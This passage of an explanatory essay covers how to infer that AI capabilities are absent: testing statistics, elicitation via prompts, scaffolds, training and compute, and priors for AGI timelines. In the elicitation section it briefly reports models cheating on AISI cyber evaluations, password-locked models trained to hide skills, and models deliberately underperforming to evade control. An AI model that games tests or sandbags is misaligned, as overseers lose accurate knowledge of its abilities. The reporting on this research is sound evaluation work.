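No finite number of failures can show that a success rate is exactly zero, so testers can only choose a threshold and try to show that the rate is below it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) treats this as a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the rate is below the threshold. With no successes, the calculation is the same as for the rule of three. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 failures to show that the rate is below 1% and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

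A test of that minimum length often fails to clear a system whose true success rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, the chance of no successes in 299 attempts is only 22%. To clear such a system reliably, testers need a longer test that allows for a few successes.

Testers can save effort by checking the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stopping once it passes a preset limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this sequential method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

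Testing many capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly ruling one out. If a system's success rate is exactly at the threshold for each of 20 capabilities, tests with a 5% error rate will wrongly place one of them below it on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, which doubles the number of failures required for each capability. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

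### Independent attempts and representative tasks

These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent. If a system gives the same wrong answer every time, 1,000 attempts provide no more evidence than one. Test sets often contain groups of similar questions, which has a similar but weaker effect. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 attempts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

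In Kaur's terms, an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one trial. Learning from failure may also raise the success rate along the way, so a bound based on separate attempts doesn't apply to a system that can study its mistakes and try again. It also doesn't apply once someone finds better prompts or tools.

The other assumption is that the tested tasks represent the ones the forecast is about. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines when a test can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. A random sample from the family is enough to support a claim about average performance, however the system works inside. But a test generally can't establish that a system follows a rule without exception, because the errors may all lie among the untested cases.

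Suppose a system correctly adds any two numbers below about a million, except in one block of a million pairs at an unknown place. There are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs, so a tester who tries 100,000 of them has only about a 9% chance of hitting the block. A tester who misses it gets the same results as from a perfect system.

The argument also applies in reverse, to a system that fails almost everywhere but succeeds in one small region. For a single-success task, that region may be all that matters. A random sample can show that a system rarely proves theorems of some kind without ruling out that it would prove a few of them easily.

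Test results can support broader conclusions when the tasks are linked. Wu and colleagues describe systems whose only possible error is to follow a wrong rule of a certain simple type. Any such rule fails on exactly half of the cases, so a few random checks will almost certainly expose it. A forecaster who wants to generalise from a null result needs a similar reason to think a system able to do the untested tasks would have managed some of the tested ones.

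Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test that gives AI systems a fixed budget to prove or disprove 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their significance, so they are not a random sample of open problems. If a system solved none of them, that would be much better evidence about its chances on other significant Erdős problems than on obscure ones that few people have tried.

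## Capabilities a system has but has not shown

Repeated failures in a test put an upper limit on a system's success rate under that test's conditions, but the system may do much better under others. In a cybersecurity test by Meta, OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When a later project ran the same model inside better software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that testers can establish what a model can do but not what it can't.

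Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's score on a particular test and the best score that any set-up could get from it, which testers don't know.

### Lower and upper bounds

Luck aside, a system is at least as capable as its best score indicates. Failing a task doesn't prove that the system can't do it, because it might have succeeded with a prompt or tool that nobody tried.

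The lower bound holds only if the success is genuine. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

Testers also have to decide how much help to allow. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A forecaster may want to use a different rule. If the question is whether anyone will have a working translation system, a model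 with a dictionary counts.

### Prompts and scaffolding

Small changes in what a model reads can change how well it performs. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The messages that follow a first answer matter too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models repeated tries at each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The extra tries raised the share of questions solved by 9.3 percentage points when the models were told only that each answer had been saved, and by 25.2 points when they were told whether it was right. Such feedback on correctness is realistic for code or formal proofs, which a machine can check, but much less so for a medical opinion.

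Scaffolding is software that lets a model act in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web searches and file reading, with five models run three times on each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also came with a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference.

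Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. In leaderboard results for 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one on the same set of questions helped some models and hurt others. In programming, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the amount of text a model processed for each task it solved differed by up to a factor of forty.

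Some scaffolding may add ability rather than uncover it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models without a scaffold to match a model of the same size that had one. The trained models always fell short, although larger models or longer written reasoning could narrow or close the gap. The paper also proves, given a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that no model of a certain kind can solve with only a short chain of reasoning. So a forecast should cover the model and scaffold together, and allow time for someone to invent the scaffold if it doesn't exist yet.

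### Further training

In 2024 METR tried to separate the effect of a developer's training from that of later improvements. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or building a small website. In a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded about 30% of the time. METR puts the rise at 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

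METR then improved the prompts, added tools and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these changes added 8 points, which could have been chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act in steps.

A later check partly supports that conclusion. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither company's scaffold gave a significantly longer time horizon. In repeated resampling of the results, Anthropic's scaffold beat METR's 50.7% of the time, and OpenAI's did so 14.5% of the time.

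Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether further training could recover a skill that testers know a model has. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to restore the full performance without the password, in several ways:

- Training on good worked answers was very efficient. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.
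- Good examples of one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds.
- Training on poor answers recovered less, however many there were.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, usually recovered most of the performance without any expert answers. It needed the model's first attempts to be reasonably good.

The locked models are positive controls because they certainly have the skill. Results from them suggest that failure after careful training is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting alone. But the training methods need either good answers to copy or decent first attempts to reward. There are no good answers to copy for a feat that no human has managed, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may then be unreliable. They also hid the skills in these models deliberately, and a skill that has never surfaced may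 be harder to bring out.

Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, and AISI has found that some can do so on purpose when prompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

### Computing time and repeated attempts

In METR's 2024 experiments, the models stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Many newer models go on improving far beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from 2025 and 2026 much larger budgets than testers usually allow. They also calculated what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the largest budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gains, in percentage points, are averages over the models:

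| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain from the increase | Gain from splitting the largest budget into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
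| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems and vary widely between models. HealthBench gives partial credit, but the comparison of ten attempts converts its scores to pass or fail.

Ten attempts are most useful when someone can pick out the correct one, as with a proof that a computer can check. But dividing the budget into ten short attempts can work less well than using it on one long attempt, as it did for three of the newest models on FrontierMath.

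Computing time has the largest effect on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly two hours to 14. One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Failing it on 10 million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks the capability, because capable models also fail at that budget.

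Larger token budgets need not cost much. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Testing gets expensive mainly because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

Several models can also work together. One of Starace's scaffolds uses the same model in three separate roles, to plan, act and rate progress. On the harder questions, it beat the simple scaffold with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's. In the 72 runs behind *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolding for a weaker one. The weaker model then performed closer to the level of much stronger models on puzzles about what other people believe. The gains shrank as the weaker model improved, because it had fewer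 mistakes left to correct.

### Developers' own tests

AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that the companies do a poor job of eliciting their models' abilities and so report much less ability than the models have. His main numerical example is RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, on which a solution supplied at the start scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. On part of it, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from the model before it, a difference of 0.03. METR had already got 0.51 from that earlier model, 0.30 more than Anthropic did.

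Anthropic wrote in its report that it had run a modified version of four of the tasks and that, because of differences in infrastructure, its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman presumes that the real difference was weaker elicitation, and says that Anthropic should explain. The published figures can't settle this, because part of the 0.30 may come from the modified tasks, and measuring that part would require running both set-ups on identical tasks. Scores had risen a lot by 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which compiles METR's runs on a pass-or-fail scale, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%.

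Stein-Perlman's example from Google DeepMind is clearer because the company revised its own figure. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

A reader replying to Stein-Perlman defended the high scores that companies require before they call a model dangerous. The reader argued that tests rarely demand long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model may do well on them and still be of little practical use. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about elicitation, because a model can have more ability than its test score shows and still be less useful than the score suggests.

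### Unreleased models

Capabilities also go unseen because laboratories hold stronger models than they release. McFadyen and colleagues analysed data that include results from an April 2026 version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had supplied privately to AISI. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Outsiders know this because Anthropic let the institute test the model and the institute published the result.

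Companies keep much of the evidence private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a risk report Anthropic published in February relies substantially on private material, including internal tests of research ability and a survey about the model's use within the company. As with AlphaGo's private win, this lowers the chance that outsiders detect a capability, which matters mainly for forecasts about the next few months.

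Private results are also easy to exaggerate. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Whatever the motive, an announcement that outsiders can't check doesn't demonstrate a capability. A test by an outside body such as AISI is better evidence, even if the public can't repeat it.

Published research lags behind even the models that anyone can use. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and ranked the models on an index that combines many tests into one score. The models in the median paper were 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the evaluation, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't say when they ran the evaluation, so many of the dates are estimates.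 Among 746 papers that give a date, the median distance was only 3.52 points.

Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. When a paper reports that AI cannot do something, a forecaster should first check which model it tested and with what tools. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the evaluations, so they can't say how many of the failures a newer model would have avoided.

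### When a failure counts again

After any failure, someone can claim that the system has the ability and would have shown it with a better prompt or ten times the budget. If no result could count against that claim, it is useless for forecasting. The harder testers have tried to draw out an ability, the more a failure should count as evidence that the system lacks it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is 50% likely to have some ability, and models without it always fail the test. If only 10% of models with the ability would pass a quick test, a failure lowers the probability to 47%. If the testers raise the budget, try several scaffolds and train the model on good examples, so that 80% of models with the ability would pass, a failure lowers the probability to 17%.

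Testers can estimate whether they have tried hard enough by plotting the score against the effort. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, too little effort was part of the reason for the failures. If the curve is flat, more effort of the same kind would probably have changed little. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if its final slope is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, but all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more computing time no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

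A flat curve is evidence only about the kind of effort the testers varied. On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing, but ten separate attempts added 28 points. A curve that is flat at zero is also weaker evidence than one that is flat at a middling score. On The Last Ones, there were no complete successes up to 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 20 million would have seen a flat line. AISI therefore also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off low, apparently because it lacked the skill, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top.

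Forecasters can also bound the gap by comparing tasks. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, an essay on LessWrong, reasons that developers have trained models intensively on tasks with checkable results, so little ability on those tasks should still be hidden at the budgets used in training. A cautious forecaster can then assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messier tasks as it does on checkable ones. If even that level falls short of the threshold, hidden ability is unlikely to make up the difference. The commenter concedes that it is hard to tell how well skill transfers between the two kinds of task, and that vastly more computing time might still reveal more ability.

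Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that developers ask what a person or group with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than search for the model's absolute ceiling. Forecasters can ask the same question, because a capability appears only when somebody finds the set-up that produces it. If a task requires a scaffold that nobody is likely to build in the next three years, the model's hidden potential to do it makes no difference to a three-year forecast.

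### Elicitation as a forecasting tool

Future models may easily do what current models can do only with elaborate help. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that elicitation experiments "show promise" as a cheap indication of where capabilities are heading, though the institute presents this as an area of interest rather than an established method. The paper cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. If developers quadrupled training compute every year and nothing else changed, elicitation would preview the capabilities of models one to two years ahead.

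A little evidence supports the idea. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from repeated tries on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, which is consistent with those models solving more tasks on the first try. This evidence is weak because it comes from only six models, and Starace's results suggest that scaffolding won't become less important in every case.

Forecasters must also state how much elicitation they assume. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, of 54% for models with a simple scaffold and 87% for models with the best available elicitation. The speed of progress also depends on elicitation effort. AISI found that, for models of the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per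 task than with 2.5 million. Two forecasters testing the same models on the same tasks could therefore extrapolate to quite different dates.

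## What years of failed attempts imply

Testers can count a system's attempts, but a forecaster looking at a whole field may know only how many years people have been trying. By 2026, researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years without success, counting from the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. How much should that lower the probability of success next year?

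The hazard rate is the probability that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate for rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die is always 5%, however many rolls have missed. Suppose the player can't see the die and thinks it equally likely to have 20 sides or 1,000. The chance of a 1 on the first roll is then about 2.6%. After 60 misses, the player should be 95% sure that the die has 1,000 sides, and the chance of a 1 on the next roll has fallen to 0.3%. In the same way, a long wait for a technology can lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next period, if nobody knew at the start how hard the technology would be.

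### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any trials are observed.

His rule follows from a short argument. Pick *p* at random between 0 and 1. For each attempt, pick another random number in the same range, and count the attempt as a success if its number is below *p*. After *n* attempts there are *n* + 1 random numbers, counting *p* itself. All the attempts have failed exactly when *p* is the smallest of these numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same argument, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing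 the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more attempts fail when *n* have failed already:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2).

If each year from 1956 to 2026 counts as one failed attempt at human-level AI, *n* is 70. The chance of success is then 1/72, or 1.4%, in the next year and 10/81, or 12%, in the next ten.

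The formula that gives these sensible-looking figures gives absurd ones for the early years. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that anyone using the rule in 1956, with no failures yet to count, would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. That makes the 12% suspect too. In Laplace's model, the only reason to doubt that AI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far, but people in 1956 already knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

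The rule also implies that a wait of *n* years will probably last about *n* more. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month, even though most buildings last much longer.

### Choosing the unit of time

A second fault of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how the forecaster divides time into attempts. If each attempt lasts two years, the rule gives an 83% chance of AI within the first ten years. The chance is 91% with one-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

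Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for Epoch AI, illustrate the fault with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten trials of a year each and gets 52%. As the periods get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If nothing has happened in a time *T*, the chance that nothing happens in a further time *t* is:

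1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

For AI, with *T* at 70 years, this gives a 1.4% chance of success in the next year and 12.5% in the next ten. Laplace's rule gives almost the same results because the choice of time unit hardly matters after so many years.

The new formula is as overconfident at the start as the old one. When *T* is close to zero, it gives a probability close to 1 that success will come within the next year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations, or when there was good reason from the outset to expect a long wait. For a more careful estimate, they suggest Davidson's method, which includes that reason in the calculation.

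### Davidson's repair

Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards received only an annual report of how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. To work out what this person should believe, he replaced the assumptions hidden in Laplace's rule with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

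- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's central value, for one year of research, is 1/300.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The more imaginary observations there are, the less each real one matters. Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.
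- The start of the regime is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The definition of a trial says what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a given increase in computing power.

If *f* is the first-trial probability and *v* the number of virtual successes, the chance of success after *n* failures is:

1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success implies 299 virtual failures. Counting one trial per year from 1956 adds 70 real failures, which makes 370 observations, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of success within the next ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, by the earlier argument with 299 virtual failures in place of Laplace's one.

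Davidson was counting from the end of 2020, after 64 failures, and got 4.2% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. (Some summaries confuse this result with the input. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his first-trial probability as 4%.)

The effect of 70 failures depends heavily on where the forecaster began:

| First-trial probability | Chance for the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance for the next ten years |
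|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 50% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure reduce Laplace's estimate of the annual chance of success by 97%, but reduce the estimate of a forecaster who started at 1/300 by only 19%. That forecaster already thought it 81% likely that those years would pass without success. A long run of failures is therefore a good reason to reject a confident forecast of early success, but it adds little to the doubts of someone who always thought the task was hard. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability rather than from the failures since.

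He admits that his evidence for that number is weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved in a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he gives AGI just a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that he puts this probability below 1/130. His best data are on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, but he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. His final range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives AGI a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036.

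The other inputs matter less when the first-trial probability is this low. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to about 3% when Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.2%, but ancient societies made very little technical progress in a year.

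### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is probably worth more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Using percentages allows for diminishing returns, because each trial takes more work than the one before.

To set the first-trial probability for this definition, he assumes that the 1/300 chance per year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so each year includes roughly two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about double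 the estimate from calendar years. The estimate rises because the extra trials after 2020 increase it by more than the extra failures before 2020 reduce it.

Under the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop one AI system. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. That would produce many trials within a few years, and his central estimate rises to 15%. Part of the increase comes from starting the count later, because he gives half the weight to counting trials only from when developers could afford about as much computing power as a human brain uses.

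For his overall estimate, Davidson gives each of the three definitions a weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI can never happen the remaining 10%. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% under his most cautious assumptions to 18% under his most aggressive.

### The evidence this leaves out

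Davidson means the 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted for the evidence he deliberately excludes, including what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what experts expect. He notes that leaving it out made his near-term figures too high in 2021, when the best systems were plainly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by the end of 2025 lowered the estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

By the end of 2025, nobody had shown a system that meets his definition. On his original assumptions about spending and research effort, the isolated forecaster should now put the chance at 4.6% or slightly less, and so be more pessimistic than in 2021. Over the same years, AI systems learned to complete software tasks that take an expert hours, but in this model those years count only as more failures. A forecaster who knows about this progress needs a way to use measurements of it as evidence, and should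 give the count of years much less weight.

*2025 in AI predictions* finds that forecasts about 2025 made in the previous two years or during 2025 mostly overestimated progress, although people who expect dramatic results are also more likely to publish near-term forecasts. It also finds that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term. This is a problem for any model that counts failures, because such a model needs a clear answer each year about whether AGI has arrived.

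### Was there a first trial?

Some critics reject this kind of model because they think inventions have no meaningful first trial. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on an electric light bulb for centuries with no chance of success, since they had no source of electric current and no theory of it. By the late nineteenth century, so much of the necessary science and technology existed that somebody was almost bound to succeed. On this view, the hazard rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, so a single first-trial probability describes neither period, and early failures provide hardly any evidence about later attempts.

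Defenders of the model reply that much invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the filament of its bulb, and each test was somewhat like a lottery ticket. But these tests came at the end of a long history, when most of the conditions for success already existed. A constant chance of success may fit that last stage quite well, but we can't tell from the number of years since 1956 whether AI research has reached it.

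Davidson responds by modeling AGI as several independent parts, all necessary. The hazard rate then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines, which is closer to what the critics describe. When he keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% in the simple model, 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred.

The answers are this close because the model includes only the fact that at least one part is missing. If a forecaster in 2020 had known how many parts were missing and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 20% with one part missing, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. Knowing what is still missing can therefore change a forecast much more than knowing how long people have been trying. The critics are right that the number of years spent trying is a poor guide to what is missing, but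 their objection doesn't show that the chance of AGI is low.

### The hope function

In some searches, failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed, whereas in all the simple models so far it lowers that chance or leaves it unchanged. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer.

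Suppose there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. Each drawer then starts with a 10% chance. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* explains that the other 20% is equivalent to two more drawers, which the searcher can imagine as locked, so there are ten equally likely places. After four empty drawers, six places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 4/6, or 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 1/6, or 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%, because only one drawer in the desk is left to search.

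Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and a similar one about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered one question about the overall chance of success and one about the chance at the next drawer or in the next few minutes. Thirty-five students saw that the overall chance falls, and 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 saw both. None got all the numbers right.

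In two-thirds of the answers, students held constant a probability that should have changed. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10%, which makes the overall chance fall too fast. Falk and colleagues suggest that the students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knew. Statistics classes may have made this worse. The students had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied the lesson to drawers, where past failures do matter.

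Showing the students a picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a lot. In one group a third of the answers were then correct, and in another more than half were. But when the same students went on to the bus problem, none of the 163 solved it.

### When failure makes the next attempt more promising

The chance for the next drawer rises because the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Each failure removes one place from a limited list, and the remaining places share the probability it leaves behind. Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers are already empty and picks one at random every time:

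| Failures so far | Careful searcher: in the desk | Careful searcher: next drawer | Forgetful searcher: in the desk | Forgetful searcher: next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

For the forgetful searcher, both chances fall, because a failed pick rules nothing out permanently and only makes it more likely that the letter is somewhere else. Laplace's rule describes this second kind of search, with an unlimited supply of similar attempts and an unknown chance of success on each.

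The essayist Gwern Branwen, who transcribed the chapter for his website, applied the hope function to AI by treating each year as a drawer. He argued that this answers a common dismissal of past forecasts. Those who dismiss them have evidence to cite. In a collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, and that predictions that had already failed looked much the same as current ones.

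Suppose that a forecaster in 1956 gave AI an 80% chance of arriving within a century, with every year equally likely. The chance for the first decade was 8%. After 70 years without AI, the chance that it arrives within the century has dropped to 55%, but the chance for the next ten years has risen to 18%. The forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, be less confident than in 1956 that AI will arrive by 2056 and still think it more likely in the coming decade than in any earlier one. The defence fails for a forecaster who simply announces a new period when the first runs out. By then, the forecaster should mostly believe that AI was never going to arrive.

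Gwern's notes to the chapter also quote a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which his analysis loosely inspired. Their model, however, makes the opposite assumption, that failures don't use up any possibilities. Each year, the toss of a coin with unknown bias decides whether AI arrives. If the chance were 10% a year, 56 years without AI would have a probability of only 0.3%. If it were 1%, or one in a million, the wait would be no great surprise. The failures are therefore strong evidence against the highest chances, though they hardly distinguish between the lower ones, and they reduce the estimated chance for the next year.

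A forecaster who expects failure to raise the near-term chance of success therefore needs a reason to think that the possibilities are running out, such as a short list of workable designs or a level of effort at which success is nearly certain. Davidson tried setting such a level by assuming that AGI would probably arrive once developers used as much computation as evolution did in producing human intelligence. His estimated chance of AGI by 2036 was then 22%, compared with 11% from his main calculation based on computing power, though a later start accounts for part of the difference.

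An end-point is only as reliable as the evidence for it. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Six Napoleons", Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next, and he finds the pearl in the last one. If none of the busts had contained the pearl, he would still have been most confident just before smashing the last one.

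## Fusion power: slow progress and forecasts that kept moving

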